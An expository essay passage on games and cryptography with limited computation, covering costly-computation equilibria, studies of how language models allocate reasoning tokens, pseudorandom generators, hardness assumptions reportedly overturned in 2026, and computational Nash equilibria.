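The framework's best-known application is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Defecting is better in a single round whatever the other player does. When the players know there will be exactly N rounds, defecting in every round is also the only equilibrium outcome. Both defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In experiments, people often cooperate anyway.

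A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If using memory doesn't lower a player's payoff, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which raises the payoff by 2. But this reply requires the player to keep track of the round number. Tit for tat needs no memory, because Halpern and Pass let each player's machine see the opponent's last move at the start of every round.

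One model adds a charge α for using any memory and discounts later rounds, so that a payoff r in round m counts as δᵐ·r, for some δ between 0.5 and 1. Defecting in the last of N rounds is then worth 2δᴺ, so counting rounds isn't worthwhile if α is at least that large. With δ = 0.9, the charge needed to deter counting is at least about 0.70 in a game of 10 rounds but only about 0.01 in a game of 50.

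A program without memory can't beat tit for tat either. It has to respond to cooperation the same way in every round, so it can't wait until the last round to defect. If it defects earlier, in round k, it gains 2δᵏ but loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹ in the next round. Halpern and Pass show that in games of more than two rounds the expected loss outweighs the expected gain, which makes tit for tat a best reply to itself.

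With a charge for memory, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can constant defection, since defecting takes no memory. The argument for cooperation also depends heavily on discounting, which makes the last round of a long game nearly worthless. Without discounting, Halpern and Pass need the charge for memory to grow without limit as the game gets longer.

Abraham Neyman had obtained cooperation in 1985 by limiting the players' computation instead of deducting it from their payoffs. His players are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and switch between them in response to the opponent's moves. In a game of N rounds, an automaton with fewer than N states can't cooperate with a cooperating opponent until the last round and then defect, because by then it must have returned to an earlier state, where it cooperated. If both players are this small, neither can exploit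 the other's tit for tat by defecting only in the last round. Larger automata can also sustain cooperation, but their strategies are more complicated. Each player forces the other to remember a short opening in which both move at random, which takes up many states that could otherwise count rounds. Halpern and Pass doubt that such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate.

Their own model also covers unequal players. If memory is free for only one player, there is an equilibrium in which the other plays tit for tat throughout and the player with free memory defects in the last round. Over 50 rounds with δ = 0.9, that defection raises the defector's payoff by about 0.01 and lowers the other player's by about 0.04. The player with free memory can do little harm here because defection is profitable only once, in the last round.

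The price of computation can also fall for every player. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2010) calls an equilibrium computationally robust if it remains at least approximately an equilibrium when players switch to computers that are faster by up to a stated amount. Cooperation through tit for tat can meet this standard. If the charge for memory halves, a game with δ = 0.9 needs to be only about seven rounds longer for the same argument to hold. Declining in the primality game is less robust. Starting from the prices above, a player who declines a 1,500-digit number should test it instead once the price of computation falls to an eighth.

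### Can a cost function excuse anything?

If the theorist can freely choose the cost function, the theory may be unable to rule anything out. Halpern and Pass raise this objection themselves. For any game and any strategies that a computer could carry out, the theorist can set the costs of all the alternatives high enough that each player's strategy is the best one whatever the others do. Costs can also leave a game with no equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors when randomizing has a cost.

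Halpern and Pass reply that people do stick with strategies they know are inferior because switching is a nuisance. They also say that the framework was never meant to restrict behavior, and that the restrictions come from particular assumptions about cost, such as that using memory is costly. This describes the framework fairly, but it means that any explanation using the framework is only as good as the evidence for its cost function.

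Halpern and Pass's treatment of health insurance shows how easily a modeler can choose costs to fit the data. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. A cost of analyzing the options explains this well, since someone with an acceptable plan has less reason to analyze the others. But William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, the economists who studied the case, also found that people are sometimes more likely to keep what they have when there are more alternatives. To explain that, Halpern and Pass add a setup cost that rises with the number of alternatives, which is plausible, but they added it to fit the finding.

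The assumption that remembering is a burden is easier to test. Halpern and Pass suggest repeating the prisoner's dilemma experiments with a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If people then cooperate less toward the end, remembering the round number was probably a burden. If nothing changes, that is evidence against the explanation.

We may not be able to tell from a bias whether thinking has a price or a cap. Two people with slightly different starting beliefs can read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. If thinking has a price, this happens when one becomes confident early and stops reading before the contrary evidence arrives. But Halpern and colleagues also describe a model by the economist Andrea Wilson in which agents show the same polarization with a fixed number of memory states and no charge for using them.

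Cognitive scientists face the same difficulty in resource-rational analysis, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes as treating bounded rationality as optimality under constraints. Researchers specify the problem a person is solving, the mental operations available, and how much time and effort each operation takes. They then derive the best way to use those operations and compare it with what people do. If people behave differently, the researchers may revise their assumptions about time and effort, so a good fit is convincing only when evidence other than the behavior under study supports those assumptions. For example, a person who quickly gives up on a puzzle may have judged correctly that more work would not help, or may care little about solving it. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* points out that a person and a language model could expect the same gain in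 accuracy from another step and still value that gain differently.

### Do language models match their effort to the task?

Effort is easier to measure in language models than in people. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users pay for it by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

Models generally use more tokens on harder problems. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, average token use grew roughly exponentially with question difficulty. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared token counts from two open models with human response times on six kinds of reasoning task. The averages for the six tasks had a correlation of about 0.89, and changing the models' effort setting between low, medium and high hardly affected it. The setting also had almost no effect on how many tokens the models used for arithmetic.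 Hu and Wang conclude that the models learn during training how much effort to give each kind of problem, and that the setting only limits the maximum. With two models and six tasks, their statistical tests of the setting's effect were inconclusive.

If they are right, models learn during training how long to think, instead of working it out for each problem. That avoids the regress, but a habit learned in training may not adjust when computation becomes more or less scarce, or when rewards change. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving seven models mathematics exams with one token budget for the whole exam. Spending a token on one question therefore meant giving up whatever it could have earned on another. Each question's point value was visible, so a rational examinee would favor the questions that offered the most expected points per token.

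The models mostly worked through the exams in the order printed. In 20-question exams, later questions tended to receive fewer tokens (the rank correlation between position and tokens was −0.48). Token use correlated only weakly with difficulty and point value, at 0.11 for each. In the five models that the researchers ran themselves, the share of questions that received serious work fell from 80% in 5-question exams to 40% in 20-question exams. When told to plan ahead, the models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favor the more valuable questions. The sample included several small models and none of the strongest commercial ones.

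In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the value of computation directly. They ran eight models, including recent commercial ones, on the same tasks at different effort settings, using one benchmark each for mathematics, science questions, software repair and work in a computer terminal. When a model solved a task at every setting, so that extra effort could not improve the result, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol, the average cost of these tasks in software repair rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning and part from taking more steps, since the model had to reread its growing history at each step.

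Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort settings. But when GPT-5.6-sol went from "high" to "xhigh" on the 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight it had solved before. Sun and colleagues don't conclude that the extra thinking did harm, because they ran each task only once per setting, and a smaller study with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. When the models chose their own effort setting after reading the task description, they did no better overall than random allocation.

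Coding agents have similar trouble predicting how many tokens they will use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with their actual use, and were systematically too low. Token use was also only weakly related to how long human experts thought a task would take (a rank correlation of 0.32), but a task that is hard for a person may be easy for a model, so this isn't evidence of irrationality. A more telling result is that the models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Some of this extra use may have been reasonable, because failure can't be known in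 advance, but Bai and colleagues suspect that the models can't reliably recognize a hopeless task.

When someone can check the answer, the effort doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Sun and colleagues tried each task at the lowest setting and repeated it at the highest only if the first attempt failed. On every benchmark, each model solved at least as many tasks this way as when it always used the highest setting. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%, although four of the other models cost more than when they always used the highest setting. Some of the improvement probably comes from having a second attempt, because the comparison gave the highest setting only one.

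*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) applies the same idea to how much of a project an agent reads before changing it. Yin and Feng measure waste as the resources an agent uses beyond the minimum needed to succeed, divided by that minimum. In a simulation of 121 code edits, one agent started with a small estimate of what it needed and read more only after a failed check. It completed every edit, using 85% fewer resources than an over-cautious agent that read as much as possible first, but only 16% fewer than one that already adapted how much it looked up. Yin and Feng could calculate the waste exactly because they had built the simulation and knew the minimum for each edit. In a small test with a real model, GPT-4o, the over-reading was milder.

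How much such a policy saves also depends on what the price includes. On the terminal tasks, Sun and colleagues' two-stage method cost GPT-5.6-terra's users 4.8% less than constant maximum effort when the price included only the provider's bill. When the price also included the user's waiting time, valued at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, the saving rose to 19.5%.

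## When are two things the same to a limited observer?

In matching pennies, a player can safely replace coin tosses with digits of pi as long as the opponent can't tell the difference in time. Cryptographers have a precise definition of "can't tell the difference", because encryption depends on it. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message should learn no more from it than from random noise.

Let X and Y be two sources of data, such as a fair coin tossed a thousand times and a program that prints a thousand bits. A test D is a program that reads a sample and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on the two sources:

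Adv(D) = | Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1] |

A test that ignores its input has advantage 0, and a test that never confuses the sources has advantage 1. X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage. (Strictly, X and Y are families of sources, with one source for each problem size n.) The computational budget only determines which tests count. If every test counts, however slow, only identical sources are indistinguishable.

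An observer with a small budget can still notice small differences by collecting evidence. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 51% of the time. After one toss, no test has an advantage above 0.01. After 10,000 tosses, a test that outputs 1 when it counts more than 5,050 heads has an advantage of about 0.68. Counting to 10,000 takes little computation, so these coins are not the same to an efficient observer.

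### Short seeds and long outputs

A pseudorandom generator turns a truly random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from n truly random bits with more than negligible advantage. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stronger definition, in which the test may also use a hint of polynomial length for each seed length.

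An unlimited observer can almost always tell G's output from a random string. If k is 128 and n is 256, G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A test can try every seed and output 1 if any of them yields the string. This test is always right about G's output and is wrong about a random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, but it may need to try 2¹²⁸ seeds.

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this requirement is equivalent to requiring that no efficient program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. The player in matching pennies needs this unpredictability. The opponent may know G as long as the seed stays secret, whereas the digits of pi have no secret seed.

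A good generator can also replace true randomness inside other efficient programs. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower on G's output than on random bits, timing it would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, and no efficient test can do that.

Pseudorandom generators depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to undo. A function f is one-way if every efficient program, given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to that value. Multiplying two large random primes is the usual candidate, since every published method for factoring the product on an ordinary computer is far slower than the multiplication.

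Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Building a generator from an arbitrary one-way function is difficult, but the proof of the other direction is short. Suppose an efficient program could often recover seeds from the output of a generator G whose outputs are twice as long as its seeds (n = 2k). We could then distinguish G's outputs from random strings by running the program on a string and checking whether G maps the recovered seed back to it, because random strings almost never have a seed. This would contradict G being pseudorandom, so G must be one-way.

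### The hybrid argument

Real observers see many samples, and small gaps can add up across them, as the two coins show. Cryptographers bound the total with the hybrid argument. Suppose no efficient test on a single sample has an advantage above ε, and an observer sees m independent samples, either all from X or all from Y.

1. Define a chain of mixed sequences H₀, H₁, …, Hₘ. In Hᵢ, the first i samples come from Y and the rest from X, so H₀ is all X and Hₘ is all Y.
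2. Suppose a test D tells H₀ from Hₘ with advantage δ. As the sequence changes from H₀ to Hₘ one sample at a time, the chance that D outputs 1 changes by δ in total, so it changes by δ/m per step on average.
3. Turn D into a test for a single unknown sample z. Pick i at random from 1 to m, draw i − 1 samples from Y, put z next, draw the remaining m − i from X, and run D on the whole sequence.
4. If z came from X, D has read Hᵢ₋₁. If z came from Y, D has read Hᵢ. The new test therefore has an advantage of exactly δ/m.
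5. No efficient test on one sample has an advantage above ε, so δ is at most mε.

If ε is negligible and m is polynomial, mε is also negligible, so an efficient observer gains nothing important by collecting more samples. For the coins, ε is 0.01, so the bound for 100 tosses is 1, which is useless, since the true figure is about 0.08.

The observer must be able to draw samples from both sources efficiently, or step 3 of the argument fails. The new test also takes longer than D because it draws m − 1 additional samples. A guarantee against single-sample tests of a given running time therefore becomes a guarantee against slightly faster tests that use many samples.

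### What a 128-bit key protects against

"Negligible" has no meaning for a key of a fixed length, so concrete security uses two numbers instead. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker that uses at most t steps has an advantage above ε.

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form, and can check 10¹⁸ keys a second, would check about 3.2 × 10²⁵ keys in a year. The chance of finding the right key in that time is about one in 11 trillion.

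The chance is much higher if the attacker doesn't care whose key it finds. Suppose a trillion people have encrypted the same message, each with a different key. The attacker can check each guess against all the encrypted messages with one table lookup, which gives it about a 9% chance of finding at least one key within a year. The chance of finding a given person's key is the same as before.

Both figures assume that no attack is better than guessing. The key length gives an upper limit on the work an attacker needs to do. The true level of security is the work required by the best attack, and nobody knows how to prove that this is large for any practical cipher.

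Some schemes give the attacker only a modest disadvantage. Finzi and colleagues mention a 1978 construction by Ralph Merkle, in which two people agree on a secret key over a public channel and an eavesdropper needs about the square of the number of steps each of them takes. If each takes 10⁹ steps, the eavesdropper needs about 10¹⁸, which the machine described above can do in one second.

### Encryption that no amount of computation can break

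The one-time pad is secure against an attacker with unlimited computation. Sender and receiver share a truly random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each bit of the message where the pad has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back. The encrypted string is uniformly random whatever the message, because for every possible message of that length, exactly one pad would have produced what the attacker sees. Any test, however much computation it uses, has an advantage of exactly 0 in telling encryptions of one message from encryptions of another.

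The drawback is that a one-gigabyte message needs a pad of eight billion secret random bits, which the two sides can never use again. If they reuse the pad, an attacker can combine the two encrypted messages to cancel it and learn exactly where the originals differ. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that any scheme with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as messages.

A stream cipher replaces the pad with the output of a pseudorandom generator G, so a 128-bit seed can encrypt the whole gigabyte. Its security follows from a short hybrid argument. An efficient attacker can tell whether message A was encrypted with G's output or a true pad with an advantage of at most ε, and the same bound holds for message B. With a true pad, encryptions of A and B look exactly the same, so the attacker can tell A from B under the stream cipher with an advantage of at most 2ε. An unlimited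 attacker can recover the message by trying every seed, since almost certainly only one will produce a readable gigabyte.

A guarantee that depends on the attacker's budget can also expire, because attackers can store what they intercept until they have faster machines or better methods. Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that some data collected today could still do damage if decrypted in ten years. A recorded one-time pad message would remain unreadable, because its secrecy does not depend on the attacker's budget.

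### Forecasts that no test can refute

In 2021 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues applied the same idea to predictions, in a paper called *Outcome Indistinguishability*. A forecaster assigns each person i a probability p(i), for instance of surviving an illness for five years. Nobody can observe that probability, only whether the person survived, so it is unclear what would make the number correct. Dwork and colleagues ask instead whether a test can tell the real outcome oᵢ from a simulated outcome õᵢ, which comes from tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p(i). The forecaster succeeds against a class of tests if every test A in the class satisfies

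| Pr[A(i, oᵢ) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õᵢ) = 1] | ≤ ε

for a randomly chosen person i.

Suppose half of the patients carry a gene that determines who survives, and nothing else in their records is related to the gene. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone passes every test that doesn't use the gene. But a test that outputs 1 when the outcome matches the gene will output 1 every time on real outcomes and half the time on outcomes simulated from the forecast, so its advantage is 0.5. Although survival isn't random here, the forecast is right for observers who can't use the gene and badly wrong for those who can.

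The same argument justifies even odds on a remote digit of pi. A forecaster who assigns probability 0.5 to each digit in a long series passes every test too limited to compute the digits, directly or by a shortcut. The digits are still not random, and the forecaster never has to treat a mathematical fact as undecided.

Forecasters like this are easy to build, at least for tests that take only the person and the outcome as input. The procedure starts with a forecast of 0.5 for everyone. Whenever some test has an advantage above ε, the procedure shifts the forecasts by ε in the direction that reduces that advantage. Each correction lowers the average squared error against the true probabilities by at least ε². That error is at most 0.25 at the start, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 for ε = 0.05. The finished forecaster then has to run up to 100 tests itself, so it needs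 more computation than any one of them. The construction doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, but finding a test with an advantage above ε may still take a long search and a lot of data.

Dwork and colleagues also consider tests that can see the forecast, question the forecaster about other cases, or read its code. They construct suitable forecasters for every level of access and show that a forecaster may have to be much more complex at the stricter levels. They take this as a reason to let auditors query a risk-scoring system, not just see its past predictions. The proof relies on hardness assumptions from fine-grained complexity, and several of that field's hardness assumptions failed in October 2026.

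### Structure and randomness

Finzi and colleagues use limited observers to measure information. In Claude Shannon's theory, the output of a generator with a 1,000-bit seed contains at most 1,000 bits of information, even if it is a million bits long. That figure is too low for an observer who can't recover the seed, because nearly all of the million bits are unpredictable to that observer.

Their definition starts from all the programs that can both generate data and calculate its probability within T steps. For a source X, they choose the program P* that minimizes

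length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the source, which measures the structure that an observer with budget T can find. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

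Truly random bits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A pattern such as 010101 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, to polynomial-time observers, the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator looks like truly random bits, with nearly n bits of entropy and an epiplexity close to constant. An observer with enough time to try every k-bit seed would describe the same output with a short program and k bits of entropy.

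More computation doesn't always reveal more structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules update a grid of cells and produce moving shapes such as gliders. An unlimited observer can run the rules and needs to know nothing else. An observer who can't run them for long enough does better by learning how gliders move and collide, so its best program may be longer than the unlimited observer's.

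The theory guarantees much less structure than Finzi and colleagues hope to measure. Assuming one-way functions exist, they prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, which is very slow, and the proof doesn't identify any of these sources. For real data, they train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how far and how slowly the prediction error falls. They say the simpler of their two methods rests on a heuristic argument. The estimate also depends on the network, so a low value may mean the data have little structure or that this network couldn't find it. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what the network learned will help with any particular task.

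### Which hardness assumptions still stand?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P = NP, an attacker could undo any easily computed function one bit at a time. The attacker would ask whether some input beginning with 0 gives the observed value, use the answer to fix the first bit, and then do the same for each remaining bit. Each answer is easy to check, so each would be easy to find.

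P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He believes that P ≠ NP and sees no good approach to proving it. Even a proof would not be enough for cryptography, as *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) points out, citing a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo. P ≠ NP means only that some cases of some problems are hard. The hard cases might be so rare that nobody ever encounters one, or they might be easy to produce but impossible to produce together with their solutions, as making a key requires.

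Several more specific assumptions failed in October 2026.

| Assumption | What it says | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | Deciding whether three of n numbers sum to 0 takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding all shortest routes among n points takes about n³ steps | False: n^2.9995 is enough |
| Exponential-time hypothesis | Solving logic puzzles called 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some c above 0 | False |
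| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT | Open |
| One-way functions exist | Some easy function is hard to undo on random inputs | Open |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, going from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2% of the work for a billion numbers, and halving the work would require n to be about 10³⁷⁶.

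The way these hypotheses were refuted is more worrying for cryptographers than the speedup. Researchers had proved that a fast method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, and many considered it, in Alman and Vassilevska Williams's words, "one of the most reliably hard problems" in the field. Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of it, which, by the old proofs, gives faster algorithms for the other problems. A security proof has the same form. It shows that breaking a cipher would solve some problem believed to be hard, so it is reassuring only if that problem is hard.

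Three weeks later OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n) steps, which is slightly less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. The algorithm doesn't speed up the best methods for other well-known hard problems, such as the traveling salesman problem.

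Each of the refuted hypotheses claimed that some problem takes a specific, large amount of time to solve. One-way functions require only that attacks take longer than any polynomial, so they can exist even though the hypotheses are false. But the main evidence for both the hypotheses and one-way functions was that many capable people had searched for faster methods for decades without finding any. That evidence is weaker now that AI systems have found methods those people missed. There has also been progress toward proving that problems are hard. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for programs that only add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the year's most important result in the field so far. Aaronson considers it a step toward P ≠ NP, and so toward the possibility of proving any cryptography secure.

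The security of encryption in use depends on how much computation the best attack now needs. At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, which underlie the new American standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Martin reports that one paper describes a better quantum attack and the other three support the standards' security. The attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Other findings by AI companies remain private. Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the National Security Agency urged an immediate move to stronger encryption after such disclosures, while government agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

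### Observers with little memory

Katz (2011) explains in *Notes on Complexity Theory* that some pseudorandomness needs no unproven assumption when observers have little memory instead of little time. In the early 1990s Noam Nisan built a generator that fools every polynomial-time program whose memory grows only in proportion to log n and that reads each random bit only once. The seed has about (log n)² bits, which is about 400 for a million bits of output, ignoring constant factors.

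In October 2026 OpenAI proved a related statement, L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n, and BPL is the class it can solve with the same memory if it may also use random bits and occasionally be wrong. The result means that low-memory programs never need randomness to solve such problems. Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, add that OpenAI's method estimates how likely the randomized program is to answer yes. They show that the result still holds if the program can reread each random bit a fixed number of times.

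No known argument derives a better generator from L = BPL. A method for removing coin flips may examine the particular program it is simulating, while a generator has to fool every program without examining it. In the other direction, a generator with a seed proportional to log n would prove L = BPL, because a program could run through all the seeds, of which there are only polynomially many, and take the majority answer. Cheng and Hoza (2022) show in *Hitting Sets Give Two-Sided Derandomization of Small Space* that even a weaker kind of generator would be enough. Before OpenAI's proof, no explicit generator had improved on Nisan's seed length in general, according to *Break Nisan's log-squared barrier*.

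L = BPL also has no bearing on cryptography, where attackers have plenty of memory. Even a few times more memory than Nisan's generator is designed to withstand can be enough to distinguish its output from random bits. The generator produces its output in blocks, each somewhat longer than the memory of the programs it is designed to fool. In a common version, every even-numbered block is a·x + b, where x is the block before it and the seed fixes a and b. An observer with room for four blocks can almost always solve for a and b, and then predict half of the remaining output.

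## What is an equilibrium among players with limited computation?

In matching pennies, an efficient opponent can gain almost nothing against a player who uses a pseudorandom generator instead of a coin. But if the game has more rounds than the seed has bits, the opponent can do very slightly better than break even by guessing the seed. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain anything by switching strategies, so two players who both use generators in such a game are not in one. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, introduced a looser standard called computational Nash equilibrium, which considers only efficient strategies and ignores negligible gains.

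"Efficient" and "negligible" describe growth, so the definition needs a game that comes in many sizes. It applies to a sequence of games G₁, G₂, G₃, … with the same players, where n might be the length of a secret key. A strategy is a single program that plays every game in the sequence. It receives n and whatever the player observes, and runs in time polynomial in n. Let Uᵢ(M; n) be player i's expected payoff in Gₙ when the players use the programs M = (M₁, …, M_c), and let Uᵢ(M′, M₋ᵢ; n) be its payoff when it alone switches to M′. The programs M are a computational Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every efficient program M′, there is a negligible function ε such that

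Uᵢ(M; n) ≥ Uᵢ(M′, M₋ᵢ; n) − ε(n) for every n

If ε had to be 0, many games with secrets would have no equilibrium, because one more guess at a secret always helps a little. Payoffs must also stay within a fixed range. If the players of Gₙ competed for a prize of 2⁻ⁿ, winning or losing the whole prize would make no difference under the definition.

The definition lets ε depend on M′ because no single negligible function covers every efficient program. For example, a program that tries every possible secret when n is at most 1,000, and gives up when n is larger, finds every secret up to size 1,000. It counts as efficient because its behavior at finitely many sizes doesn't affect how its running time grows. A similar program succeeds up to size 1,001, and so on. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2015) point out in *Computational Extensive-Form Games* that a computational Nash equilibrium is therefore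 not an ε-Nash equilibrium in the usual sense.

### A puzzle neither player can solve

In their paper on games without equilibria, Halpern and colleagues describe a game with a single puzzle. Both players see f(x), where f is a one-way function and x is a random string of n bits, and each outputs a string. If f maps only one player's string to f(x), that player wins 1 from the other. Otherwise both get 0.

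A player with unlimited computation can solve the puzzle by trying all 2ⁿ strings. A player who solves it earns 0 if the opponent also solves it and 1 if the opponent doesn't, while a player who fails earns −1 or 0 in the same two cases. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to solve it.

Two efficient players are in equilibrium when both output random strings. A player who switches to another efficient program gains only if that program solves the puzzle, which happens with negligible probability. The payoff is 0, as it is for unlimited players, but the behavior is completely different. Any other two efficient programs are also in equilibrium, including two that always print zeros, because no efficient program can win noticeably often.

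A limit on computation can change who wins a game. In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) discuss a game in which the first player chooses an n-bit string x and sends f(x) to the second, who then guesses x. The function f is a one-way permutation, meaning a one-way function that maps different n-bit strings to different n-bit strings. The second player wins 1 from the first if the guess is right and loses 1 otherwise. A second player with unlimited computation always wins. If both players are limited to efficient computation, it is an equilibrium for both to choose at random, and the second player then almost always loses.

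### Envelopes made of numbers

Two people who can't move at the same time can still play a version of matching pennies with an envelope. The first player seals a 0 or a 1 inside, the second names a bit, and the first then opens the envelope or destroys it. The first player wins 1 from the second if the opened envelope holds a different bit from the one named, and loses 1 to the second otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses a bit by tossing a fair coin, and each has an average payoff of 0.

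Players without an envelope can use a commitment scheme. The first player computes a string from its bit and some random digits and sends the string to the second. It later opens the commitment by sending a key that lets the second player check the bit. No efficient program can tell commitments to 0 from commitments to 1, and each commitment can be opened to only one bit, so the first player can't change the bit after sending the string.

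Halpern and colleagues define when a sequence of cryptographic games like this one represents an ordinary finite game. They prove that each Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game then gives a computational Nash equilibrium of the sequence. Suppose an efficient deviation from the computational equilibrium gained at least 1/nᶜ, for some constant c, at infinitely many sizes n. The definition requires that no efficient test can distinguish the outcomes of this deviation from those of some strategy in the ordinary game. But no strategy in the ordinary game gains anything over the equilibrium, so an efficient test could tell the two apart by sampling many outcomes and comparing the average payoffs, which contradicts the definition.

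The theorem lets an analyst look for equilibria in a small game with envelopes and deal with the cryptography separately. The converse fails because the cryptographic game can have equilibria that the envelope game lacks. Suppose both players earn 1 when their bits match. The first player can commit to a random bit using a key that the second already knows, and the second can then read the bit and match it every time. A real envelope would prevent this because the second player couldn't see the bit before choosing.

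### Replacing a mediator

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin asked whether two players could do without a trusted mediator. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which the players do better the more they can coordinate. Each player either dares or chickens out. If both chicken out, each gets 4. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, both get 0.

| How the players choose | Average payoff to each |
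|---|---|
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 2.5 |
| A public coin decides which one dares | 3 |
| A mediator privately tells each what to do | 3⅓ |

The mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: the first player dares alone, the second dares alone, or both chicken out. It tells each player only its own move. A player told to dare knows that the other will chicken out, so obeying earns 5 and disobeying earns 4. A player told to chicken out thinks the other is equally likely to dare or chicken out, so either move earns 2.5 on average and it has no reason to disobey. Game theorists call such a plan a correlated equilibrium.

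The mathematician Imre Bárány had shown that two unlimited players can't replace the mediator by talking to each other before the game. Conversation gets them only payoffs that they could also reach by choosing at random among the game's Nash equilibria, which in Chicken means at most 3 each if they want equal payoffs. Dodis and colleagues proved that efficient players can match the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium, assuming secure two-party protocols exist. For a short list of outcomes like the one in Chicken, they give a protocol for two players they call the Preparer and the Chooser:

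1. The Preparer shuffles the list of three outcomes, encrypts the two moves in each outcome separately, and sends the result.
2. The Chooser picks one of the encrypted outcomes at random. It re-encrypts the Preparer's move so that the Preparer won't recognize it, and sends it back.
3. The Preparer decrypts this move and so learns what to do, but not which outcome the Chooser picked.
4. The Preparer reveals the Chooser's three moves in their shuffled order, along with the random digits it used to encrypt them. The Chooser checks them and reads its own move.

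After each of the first two steps, the sender also proves that it followed the instructions, without revealing its secrets. If the Chooser's move is to chicken out, that move appears twice in the list, and the Chooser can't tell whether the Preparer will dare.

A cryptographic protocol usually ends when one side catches the other cheating, but these players must still play Chicken afterward. Dodis and colleagues have the honest player hold the cheater to its minmax payoff, the lowest that one player can force on another. The honest player does so by daring, which leaves the cheater with at most 1. A player who follows the protocol expects at least 2.5 whichever move it is told to play, so a player gains by cheating only if it goes undetected, which happens with negligible probability.

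### Threats nobody would carry out

Punishing a cheater can also hurt the player who does it. A Nash equilibrium can still include the threat of such a punishment, because players who follow the equilibrium never have to carry it out. Game theorists call a threat empty if the player making it would not want to carry it out. Dodis and colleagues acknowledged that their result allowed empty threats.

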